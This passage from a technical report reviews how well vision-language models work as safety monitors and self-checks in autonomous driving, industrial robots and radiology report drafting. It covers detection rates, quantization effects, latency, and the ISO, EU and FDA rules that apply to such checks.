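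For the video test, the model received five frames covering five seconds and could answer only "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown". The clips came from practice material for the British driving theory test. The published counts total 246 cases (66 anomalous and 180 normal), 22 more than the 224 clips mentioned in the paper.

| Weight format | Recall | Normal cases flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Time per check |
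|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 77.3% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 75.8% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

The 16-bit version was fast enough for two checks a second but flagged 84 of the 180 normal cases. Runwal and colleagues propose acting only after several positive results in a row. If results were independent, requiring three would reduce false alarms to about 10% of normal cases and recall to about 46%. Successive windows overlap, so both rates would probably fall less. The windows in the test started two seconds apart. At that spacing, waiting for two more results would add four seconds, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 111 meters.

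*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) measures how waiting for repeated alarms affects precision and recall. Its monitor uses a separate language model to judge whether a driving model's planned path matches the maneuver it has described in words. Requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%. Requiring three lowered recall to 44% without raising precision further.

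### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 7 at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, not counting some extra data for scaling. A smaller model fits on cheaper hardware, which matters in a car. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. This makes most of the weights slightly wrong, and the errors can accumulate as the calculation passes through the network.

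Fewer bits don't always make a model faster. INT8 was slower than BF16 in the observer study because the extra conversion steps added more time than the simpler arithmetic saved. NF4 saved 0.049 seconds per check, the time a vehicle at 100 km/h takes to travel 1.4 meters, but recall on video fell from 77.3% to 10.6%.

A quick retest might not have revealed this. Accuracy on video rose from 59.8% to 68.7% with NF4, because most cases were normal and the NF4 model labeled 90% of all cases normal. Recall on still images would also have been reassuring, since it was slightly higher with NF4 (47.0%) than with INT8 (45.1%).

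Video itself may not have been the problem. The best still-image results came from a long prompt that had the model reason before answering, but in the video test it could output only three tokens. The model may have needed that reasoning when compressed to NF4. The result also comes from one model and 66 anomalous cases, and other models may tolerate compression better.

A developer can't find out how quantization affects the check without testing. A quantized model has the same name and training as the original but different weights, so the team should treat it as a new version and repeat the tests for each type of input and each driving condition. A certificate that gives the model version should also give the weight format.

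### Reading the study's hazard table

Runwal and colleagues also present a hazard analysis under ISO 26262:

| Event | ASIL | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| The observer triggers the fail-safe system needlessly | B | Precision of at least 80%; wait for repeated alarms |
| The observer misses a hazard | D | Recall of at least 90%; redundant detection |
| The verdict takes too long | B | At most 1 second; a watchdog timer |
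| Recall collapses unnoticed with NF4 on video | D | No NF4 for video |

The percentages are the team's own, since ISO 26262 doesn't attach a recall figure to any ASIL. The table also gives no severity, exposure or controllability ratings to support its ASILs, some of which are hard to reconcile. A verdict that arrives too late can have the same consequence as a missed hazard, yet the table rates late verdicts B and missed hazards D. The paper also argues that needless triggers are more disruptive than misses because the main driving software handles the misses, which seems to contradict the table's stricter rating for misses.

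The paper states that the system meets its precision goal, at 82.8%, and falls 13 points short on recall, at 77.3%. These figures come from different configurations. The precision figure is for NF4 on still images, where recall was only 47.0%. The recall figure is for BF16 on video, where precision was 37.8%. No configuration meets the recall target.

The 82.8% precision is only slightly higher than the 79% that flagging every image would have given, because about 79% of the still images were anomalous (they showed damaged roads). NF4 also flagged 38% of the undamaged roads, so its precision would be much lower on real roads, where hazards are rare. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it meets the recall target.

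In November 2026, the same group tested a much slower approach in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026). A 27-billion-parameter model worked out what a car should do in a scene, then compared this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it detected 77.3% of the inappropriate actions and flagged 12% of the appropriate ones. This is a much better balance of detections and false alarms than the observer's, although the tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. In a nearly identical run on an H200, a data-center processor, the median delay was 46.9 seconds, and one clip in ten took more than 110.6 seconds. Adejumo and colleagues state that the measured delay does not establish that the method can work in real time.

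### A fast detector with a slow reasoner

Two-stage designs avoid running a slow model on every frame. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built one for a small drone. It works as follows:

1. An object detector lists what is in view, and a small language model converts the list into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning.
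2. The system compares this embedding with stored ones from normal operation and reports an anomaly if nothing similar is on record.
3. After an anomaly, a larger language model in the cloud decides whether to carry on or to choose one of a few recovery options, such as a second landing site.
4. While it waits, the drone moves only in ways that keep the recovery options open, which usually means slowing down.

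| Component | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.025 s |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s |
| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning in the cloud | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4, reasoning in the cloud | 18.88 s |

The detector and MPNet together could run 18.8 times a second on a computer small enough for the drone. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery option the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery plan only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

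The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the slow model answers within a set time. The limit was assumed to be 1.5 seconds in simulation and was set to 4.3 seconds for the real drone. In 500 trial queries, 5% took longer than 4.3 seconds, but none did during the flights. The drone flew at no more than 1 meter per second, so it could travel at most 4.3 meters in that time, whereas a car at 100 km/h would travel 119 meters.

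The slow model also can't catch anomalies that the fast stage misses. In simulated driving, MPNet flagged 69% of anomalies and Mistral 95%, each with false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. Those results used correct object lists. With the object detector's own lists, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. A missed pedestrian is especially hard for this design to catch, because a list like "car, car, traffic light green" resembles those from thousands of ordinary streets and would probably never trigger the second stage.

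The first stage doesn't have to use language. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a robot monitor that learns what successful movements look like and raises an alarm in under 100 milliseconds. According to the survey, slower diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

Another option is a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Yu and colleagues tested one called Jev 1.14. Its median delay was 0.10 seconds, roughly the interval at which the driving model makes a new plan. It caught 88% of the plans that didn't match their descriptions but also flagged 30% of those that matched.

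### Warning, slowing and stopping

A warning is the mildest reaction, but it needs somebody who can act on it. A driver first has to look up and understand the situation. In a driverless taxi, the warning has to go to a remote operator, which adds further delay.

Slowing down gives the monitor more time. In the worst case above, with three checks and a badly timed frame, the car needed 39.0 meters to stop from 50 km/h, but it would need only 20.5 meters from 30 km/h. Slowing gently is also less likely to surprise the driver behind than braking suddenly. However, the 16-bit observer flagged nearly half of all normal cases, so a car that slowed at each alarm would spend much of its time driving slowly unnecessarily.

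A minimal-risk maneuver makes a crash less likely, usually by stopping the car at the roadside or in its lane. After a false alarm, it can leave a working car stopped in traffic, where another vehicle may hit it. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to perform this maneuver for every perception error, since many errors, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path, don't matter.

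The SPARQ system takes information about a suspected error, such as the estimated position and speed of a missed vehicle, and assesses whether the planned path is still safe. If it isn't, SPARQ suggests another path. It runs 42 times a second, with false alarm and false acceptance rates both between 8% and 9%. A VLM check would have to supply the missing object's position for this to work, so an answer of "yes, someone is missing" would not be enough.

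Developers can also require stronger evidence for more disruptive reactions. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* scores each plan from 1 to 5. When only the lowest score raised an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, depending on the judging model, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive reactions such as a fallback maneuver. When any score below 5 raised an alarm, the monitor caught nearly all mismatches, but most alarms were false. That setting suits a minor reaction, such as recording the plan for later review. A car could use both settings at once, although the first would still miss most of the mismatches that call for a strong reaction.

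### Late, inconsistent and missing verdicts

A VLM that writes out its reasoning has no fixed running time, because the length of its answer varies. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model took a median of 30.5 seconds, mainly because it generated about 4,800 tokens per verdict. The much larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on its host's servers, generated about 690 tokens and took 3.75 seconds, but one in twenty of its verdicts took more than 12.3 seconds. A time budget has to allow for these slow cases, not just the median. A monitor that runs twice a second and is late 5% of the time would be late 360 times an hour.

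Developers can cap the length of the model's answer, but a capped answer may end before the verdict. In one of the comparisons by Adejumo and colleagues, about 10% of outputs reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Doubling the limit raised correct verdicts from 52 to 58 out of 72 but increased the longest possible delay. The car should treat an unfinished answer as a rejection, so a tight limit produces false alarms.

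Verdicts on the same input can also change between runs. Adejumo and colleagues ran their monitor on the same 80 clips with three random seeds and got 68, 68 and 64 correct verdicts. Taking a majority vote over three samples for the first step gave 66, so the extra calls brought no improvement. An assessor should ask for results from several runs. Fixing the seed makes a model on the car's own computer more repeatable. However, a sampling check depends on varied answers, and a hosted service may not offer a fixed seed.

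Cloud services make delays vary. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports delays of 2.5 to 25.2 seconds, averaging 6.0 seconds, over 125 trials with a robot that relied on external services. The connection can also fail completely. *Maxwait* (2026) describes a local timer that still detects a missing message within a fixed time when this happens, as long as the local computer is working.

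Deciding what the car should do when the timer expires is harder. Sinha and colleagues leave that choice to future work. If the car stops, a network outage could halt every car in the area at once, some in tunnels or on fast roads. If it drives on, the rest of the system has to be safe enough without the cloud check, and the check can't receive safety credit for that part of the journey.

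## Robots: machinery rules and failure detection by language models

A robot arm fixed to a factory floor has an easier fallback than a car, because it can usually stop. Machinery standards rate the stopping function, and the rating sets how reliable its components must be. A VLM that protected workers from the arm would need the same rating as any other protective device, but one that only judges whether the robot has picked up the right part usually needs no rating. Most of the robot experiments concern this second job.

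### Performance levels, categories and SILs

Designers of machine controls mostly use ISO 13849, which grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the least strict, to PL e. They choose the level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. Suppose an arm could crush the hand of a worker who reaches in all day. If the worker could usually pull away in time, the function that stops the arm needs PL d, and otherwise PL e. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). Both scales limit the average rate of dangerous failures:

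| ISO 13849 | Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | no equivalent |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

ISO 13849 also sorts designs into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and Category 2 adds a periodic test of that channel. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which in practice usually means two channels. In Category 4, a build-up of undetected faults must not disable it either. The category, the reliability of the components and the diagnostic coverage together determine which PL a design reaches.

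ISO 10218 applies these scales to industrial robots. Its previous edition required PL d and Category 3 almost everywhere. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, the 2025 edition instead gives each safety function a default level. An emergency stop needs PL c. A protective stop, triggered by a light curtain or similar device, needs PL d, as does the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 mm/s. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are a separate class and usually need only PL b.

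*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-controls maker KEBA, lists three ways to meet the revised minimum: PL d with Category 3, SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

### Two channels running one model

A VLM that checks its own view of a workspace is not a Category 3 design, because the answer and the check depend on the same camera and processor. A single memory fault or a smear on the lens can cause both to fail.

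A team could instead install two cameras and two computers, run the same VLM on each, and let either one stop the arm. It would then have to show enough protection against common cause failure, in which one root cause disables both channels. ISO 13849 does this with a points system for Categories 2, 3 and 4. The pass mark is 65 out of 100. The points in the 2015 edition are:

| Measure | Points |
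|---|---|
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 |
| Diversity of technology or design | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overheating and similar | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible failures | 5 |
| Training of the designers | 5 |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference or contamination | 25 |
| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

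The two identical VLM channels could score 75 without any points for diversity or well-tried components, which is enough to pass even though both overlook the same gloved hand.

Engineers designed the table for hardware, so this is not really a flaw in it. ISO 13849 has separate rules for software specification, coding and testing, and these fit a neural network about as badly as the equivalent rules in ISO 26262 do. But a supplier could quote the score as evidence of independence, and an assessor should not accept it for the learned part. The standard's simplified calculation assumes that a design with a passing score loses both channels in about 2% of dangerous failures. In the *Verification Mirage* audit of medical images, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. The two figures measure different things, but the 2% assumption clearly can't be applied to a self-checking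 VLM.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers robots but not ordinary road vehicles. Its Annex I lists the products that need special assessment, and Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and such systems when built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that everything in Part A requires third-party assessment. The manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

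The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term probably covers models whose weights stay fixed after training, because their behavior still comes from learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it gains from a broad reading. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior over its life. This gives some support to a narrower reading, because it suggests behavior that changes after sale.

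IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission released four chapters of its own guide to the regulation in November 2026, but that the drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

The answer may hardly matter for a VLM sold separately as a person detector, because devices that detect people are also in Part B of the list. Manufacturers of Part B products can skip the notified body only if they follow harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements, which is probably possible for a light curtain but not for a VLM. The definition matters more when a robot maker builds the VLM into its own machine, because on the narrow reading the maker might be able to do its own assessment of the system.

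Other requirements apply regardless of who does the assessment. If part of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. This works for a broken cable, but when a vision-language model overlooks a hand, no part has failed, so the stop isn't triggered. Control systems with self-evolving behavior must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

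Two later amendments leave the application date unchanged. The 2024 amendment concerns emergencies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, removes machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable requirements for high-risk products. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after this amendment still gives January 20, 2027 as the application date.

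Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' protection unsettled until 2028. That seems overstated, because the same amendment delays the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products to the same day, and the Machinery Regulation's third-party assessment starts in January 2027 regardless. Their objection about records is stronger. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognize a person, and nobody at the workplace can find out why. The Regulation makes the stored data available only to show conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority, so drivers and safety representatives have no right to it.

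The Commission listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a harmonized standard on September 7, 2026, but under the old directive. The standard will probably need a new listing before manufacturers can rely on it in the same way under the Regulation.

### Legged and humanoid robots

A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to end with the energy supply cut off, but it also requires that a power failure not create a hazard and that machines be stable enough not to overturn. A separate clause allows a stop with the power on if the control system monitors it. A humanoid would have to rely on that clause, which would make its balance controller part of the safety function.

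Assessors do not yet have a dedicated ISO standard for deciding what a safe stop is for a humanoid. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, covers robots for industrial environments. It excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, so it leaves out many of the uses that humanoid makers promise. ISO has been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including legged ones, but it was at the working-draft stage in 2025, and ISO standards often take about three years. Without such a standard, Google's demonstration of a VLM halting a humanoid near a person is encouraging as a feature but is little evidence of what safety rating the function could reach.

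### Judging whether the robot succeeded

Robot developers increasingly have a vision-language model watch a recording and decide whether the robot completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, such as a peg stopping just short of its hole. None of the judges had chosen the robot's actions, so the study tested checking by a separate model rather than self-verification.

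The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. It did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved and much worse when it depended on physical contact. No model exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success, which in a monitor leads to false acceptances. More reasoning did not help, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best judge's score by 2.4 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but any model will be limited if the camera can't show whether two parts are touching.

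Specialized training made little difference outside familiar settings. All five detectors built for robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a 27-billion-parameter judge trained on about 52,600 attempts. The judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by one type of robot. On robots and laboratories absent from its training, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for the model it was trained from. A factory that never changes its robot could benefit from such training, but it would need to test the judge again after moving the camera or buying a different arm.

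In both studies, the model judges an attempt after it ends. Its judgment can trigger a retry, but it comes too late to stop the robot from knocking something over.

### Detecting failure during the movement

Monitors that run during an attempt are usually much smaller than a VLM. Many watch a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a separate vision network to estimate how likely the current attempt is to fail. A second network predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes its next planned movements, and scores that predicted future as well. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

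Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other monitors on simulated tasks in which the acting model, OpenVLA, succeeded 53.6% of the time. Among the other monitors, SAFE uses the acting model's internal signals, and FIPER checks for unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions. The percentages below are calculated from the study's published averages.

| | Failures detected | Successful attempts flagged | Average progress of the attempt at the alarm |
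|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 17% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 49% | 12% | 27% |
| FIPER | 69% | 7% | 73% |

The last column includes only detected failures. ReAP caught the most failures and warned earliest, but it also interrupted more than a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded. FIPER raised few false alarms, but most of its alarms came when the attempt was nearly over. ReAP's early alarms may partly reflect difficult tasks or starting positions rather than errors already under way. With a different acting model, ReAP detected 78% of failures with 5% false alarms, while SAFE detected 84% with 11% false alarms, so neither is better everywhere.

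SAFE is closer to self-verification than ReAP is, because its evidence comes from inside the model that chose the action. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes another monitor of this kind, in which small classifiers use the acting model's internal signals to estimate how far the task has advanced. The monitor raises an alarm when progress is abnormal. It trains only on successful attempts and runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external foundation model. Its AUROC was 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a check for unusual internal signals with a test of whether successive planned movements agree. This test is a form of self-consistency and adds very little delay.

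These checks can detect task failure even if the model misunderstands the scene, since a robot that keeps missing a cup makes no progress. They are less promising for detecting a person's hand in the workspace, because the task may go to plan until the arm hits it.

A VLM can also help detect failures without running while the robot moves. *RAFAIL* (2026) transfers a VLM's knowledge of a task into a fast detector that tracks relationships such as the one between the gripper and an object. On three real tasks, it reached 73.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Navasardyan and colleagues describe an earlier system, Sentinel, that uses a statistical check to detect erratic movements and a VLM to detect lack of progress.

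### A hand in the workspace

Suppose a robot arm places parts in a tray. A worker in a gray glove reaches in to straighten one, and the gripper hides most of the worker's forearm from the camera. A VLM reports that the workspace is empty. Five repeated queries give the same answer, and the model answers no when asked whether any part of a person is visible, so the arm starts to move.

A light curtain across the opening would have detected the glove when it broke the beams, whatever its color. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers can specify how small and dark an object the scanner must detect, and an assessor can test this with a cylinder, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for every way a hand might appear in a VLM's input images.

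The VLM is also slow. Machine designers place a protective device far enough away that the machine stops before a person arrives, using this calculation:

distance = approach speed × (detection time + stopping time) + an allowance for reach

The table uses an approach speed of 1.6 m/s, a common design value, and an arm stopping time of 0.3 seconds. It leaves out the allowance. The detection times for the curtain and scanner are illustrative. The VLM needs one call to answer and one to check, each taking the 0.485 seconds that Runwal and colleagues measured.

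| | Detection time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 0.02 s | 0.51 m |
| Laser scanner | 0.08 s | 0.61 m |
| VLM with self-critique | 0.97 s | 2.03 m |

If the worker reaches in just after the VLM has captured an image, the distance grows to 3.6 meters. Slowing the arm to 250 mm/s does not fix this, because the arm still travels 24 centimeters in 0.97 seconds, enough to trap a hand against the tray.

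Certified devices can also miss people. A basic light curtain detects someone crossing it but not someone already inside, and a scanner can miss a hand reaching over its plane. Designers compensate with device placement, extra sensors and a restart button outside the cell. They can also limit the arm's force so that contact does not injure anyone, with separate limits for trapping a hand and for only pushing it aside. A VLM might notice a person the other devices miss, so letting it slow or stop the arm can make the cell safer, provided the other devices meet PL d without it.

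The same VLM could more reasonably check whether each part is in the tray:

| | Protecting the worker | Detecting a failed placement |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a false acceptance | A crushed hand | A scrapped part or a jam |
| Result of a false alarm | The arm stops | The arm repeats a placement |
| Time available | A fraction of a second | Often several seconds |
| Required rating | PL d by default | None, unless a failure can hurt someone |

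The exception in the last row depends on the load. If the arm carries a 20-kilogram casting over a walkway, detecting a poor grip protects people below, so the check becomes a safety function. A retry can also create a hazard. A worker is especially likely to reach in after a jam, which is also when the VLM may report a failed placement and send the arm back. The scanner therefore has to trigger the arm's protective stop directly, so that the VLM cannot restart the arm while the scanner detects someone.

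## Medical imaging: device rules and checks on generated reports

A VLM that drafts an X-ray report can cause harm by missing a finding, such as a collapsed lung that then goes untreated, or by inventing one that leads to an unnecessary scan or procedure. A radiologist reads the draft before it becomes the final report, and a check on it can usually take minutes because the draft doesn't control a moving machine. MirageCheck's nine or so model calls per answer would take too long in a moving car but would hardly matter for a routine X-ray that waits an hour for a radiologist. Emergencies are an exception, because a doctor may act on a preliminary report.

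### Risk controls and software classes

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard has no equivalent of the ASIL. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates each risk, controls it and then assesses the risk that remains. For a draft report, the manufacturer might trace a sequence in which the VLM omits a collapsed lung, the radiologist signs the report without noticing, and the patient goes untreated.

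ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in order of preference: a safer design, protective measures in the device, then safety information and training for users. A more accurate VLM would belong to the first group, a self-check to the second, and advice to read the image before the draft to the third. The manufacturer has to verify that each control works, so a self-check can count as a risk control only for the reduction that the manufacturer can demonstrate. The manufacturer also has to look for any new risks a control creates, such as radiologists reading a draft less carefully because the software labels it "verified".

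IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. The version amended in 2015 has three safety classes. Class A software can't lead to an unacceptable risk, Class B software could lead to a non-serious injury, and Class C software could lead to serious injury or death. When choosing the class, the manufacturer assumes the software will fail and considers only controls outside the software system, such as hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure.

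A missed collapsed lung can kill, so a VLM that drafts chest X-ray reports starts in Class C. A self-check within the same software system does not lower the class. A radiologist's review could, because it is a clinical procedure, but only if radiologists catch enough of the VLM's omissions.

Parts of one software system can have different classes if the manufacturer explains how it keeps them separate, for example by running them on different processors. This segregation, like freedom from interference in ISO 26262, does not stop a VLM and its check from missing the same finding.

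### The FDA and report-writing models

The FDA's updated guidance on decision-support software may relax the rules for tools that only summarize a radiologist's own findings. Software that analyzes images directly is still a regulated device, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. This includes a VLM that drafts a report from an X-ray.

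The FDA does not appear to have authorized any such VLM by late November 2026. Several have a Breakthrough designation, which gives the developer more contact with the agency and priority in its review but does not mean the device is safe or effective. Cognita CXR received one in March and was reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to get it, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc's First Read followed in June. It drafts preliminary reports that cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. Harrison.ai announced its designation in November. According to its press release, only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

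Two products that the FDA cleared in 2026 come close. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detector that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model. UpDoc's software was the first cleared device in which patients interact with a language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The FDA is willing to clear both kinds of technology, at least for narrower tasks than writing a radiology report.

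Developers update VLMs often, and submitting every update for FDA authorization would be slow. In December 2024, the FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get planned updates authorized in advance. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances included such a plan by 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. For a self-checking VLM, the tests should cover the draft reports and the self-check together.

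### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, a VLM that drafts reports has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A notified body must assess devices in these classes.

The AI Act adds a second set of requirements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device that needs a notified body under the MDR automatically counts as high-risk. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements but left medical devices in, despite lobbying by MedTech Europe, whose *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the industry's objections. The high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes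 that only one of the harmonized standards for these rules, the one on quality management, has appeared so far.

The European Union's amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health. A company selling a separate checker for radiology reports would have a weak case for calling it quality control if hospitals used it to catch missed findings, because its purpose would then be to protect patients.

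The overlap between the two laws may not last. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, with the MDR as the main framework. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

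### RadFlag

Neither the US nor the EU rules set a minimum share of errors that a self-check must catch, so a manufacturer has to rely on experiments. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) adapted self-consistency to chest X-ray reports. A VLM writes one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first report, and the method flags sentences with too little support. To avoid being flagged, a sentence needed support from at least six reports for MedVersa and at least four for RaDialog, the two VLMs tested.

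Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds on 300 reports and tested them on another 208 for each model. They used a conformal method to keep wrongly flagged sentences to about 5%. The method limits false alarms, but a safety monitor would normally need a limit on false acceptances.

| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences flagged | 147 of 522 (28%) | 153 of 644 (24%) |
| Correct sentences flagged | 54 of 906 (6%) | 61 of 711 (9%) |
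| Flags that were deserved | 73% | 71% |

A flag is fairly good evidence that a sentence is wrong, but the check accepted about three quarters of the false sentences. It did better on some subjects than others. It flagged 54 of MedVersa's 141 false sentences about tubes and other devices, but only 9 of 72 about the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Statements about collapsed lungs belong to the pleural group. (Two column headings in the published breakdown seem to be swapped, and these figures follow the overall totals.)

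The method can also miss errors of detail. GPT-4 counts another report as supporting a sentence even if the two differ somewhat in severity or location, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid flagging correct sentences over small variations. A draft that puts fluid on the wrong side of the chest might therefore pass even when the other reports put it on the correct side.

Radiology reports give a sampling check one advantage over lists of objects on a street because they often state what is absent, as in "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). RadFlag flags that sentence in a MedVersa report if at least five of the ten other reports describe a pneumothorax. If the model misses the pneumothorax in most of its reports, the sentence passes. If the draft doesn't mention pneumothorax at all, RadFlag has no sentence to test. Zhang and colleagues leave detecting omissions to future methods.

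They also used the flags to sort whole reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences contained an average of 4.2 false sentences, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. A hospital could use the flags to decide which drafts to discard, but it could not assume the rest were correct.

The measurements are uncertain because GPT-4 both ran the check and graded the sentences against the original radiologists' reports. Clinicians agreed with its grades on 84% of 547 sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's errors in the two roles could be correlated and make the check look better than it is. Both VLMs are also old.

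### Semantic entropy and groups of models

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt et al., 2025) tested semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the filter rejected questions whose answers varied too much in meaning. With the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8% on its remaining 499 questions.

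These percentages imply that the filter rejected about 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones. For GPT-4.1, it rejected only 43% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate, but it repeated more of its errors from one answer to the next. If a hospital had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept the same threshold, the filter would have caught a smaller share of wrong answers. The questions had short answers, which are easier to compare than full reports.

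Comparing several different models can remove many more invented findings. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six VLMs on 856 chest X-rays and found that combining all six reduced fabrications by up to 84.8%. A group of three did about as well and cost half as much to run. However, combining the models increased omissions, probably because a true finding that only one or two models notice looks much like an invented one. The VLMs also invented common findings too often and missed rare ones, so a rare disease is especially likely to be left out of a combined report.

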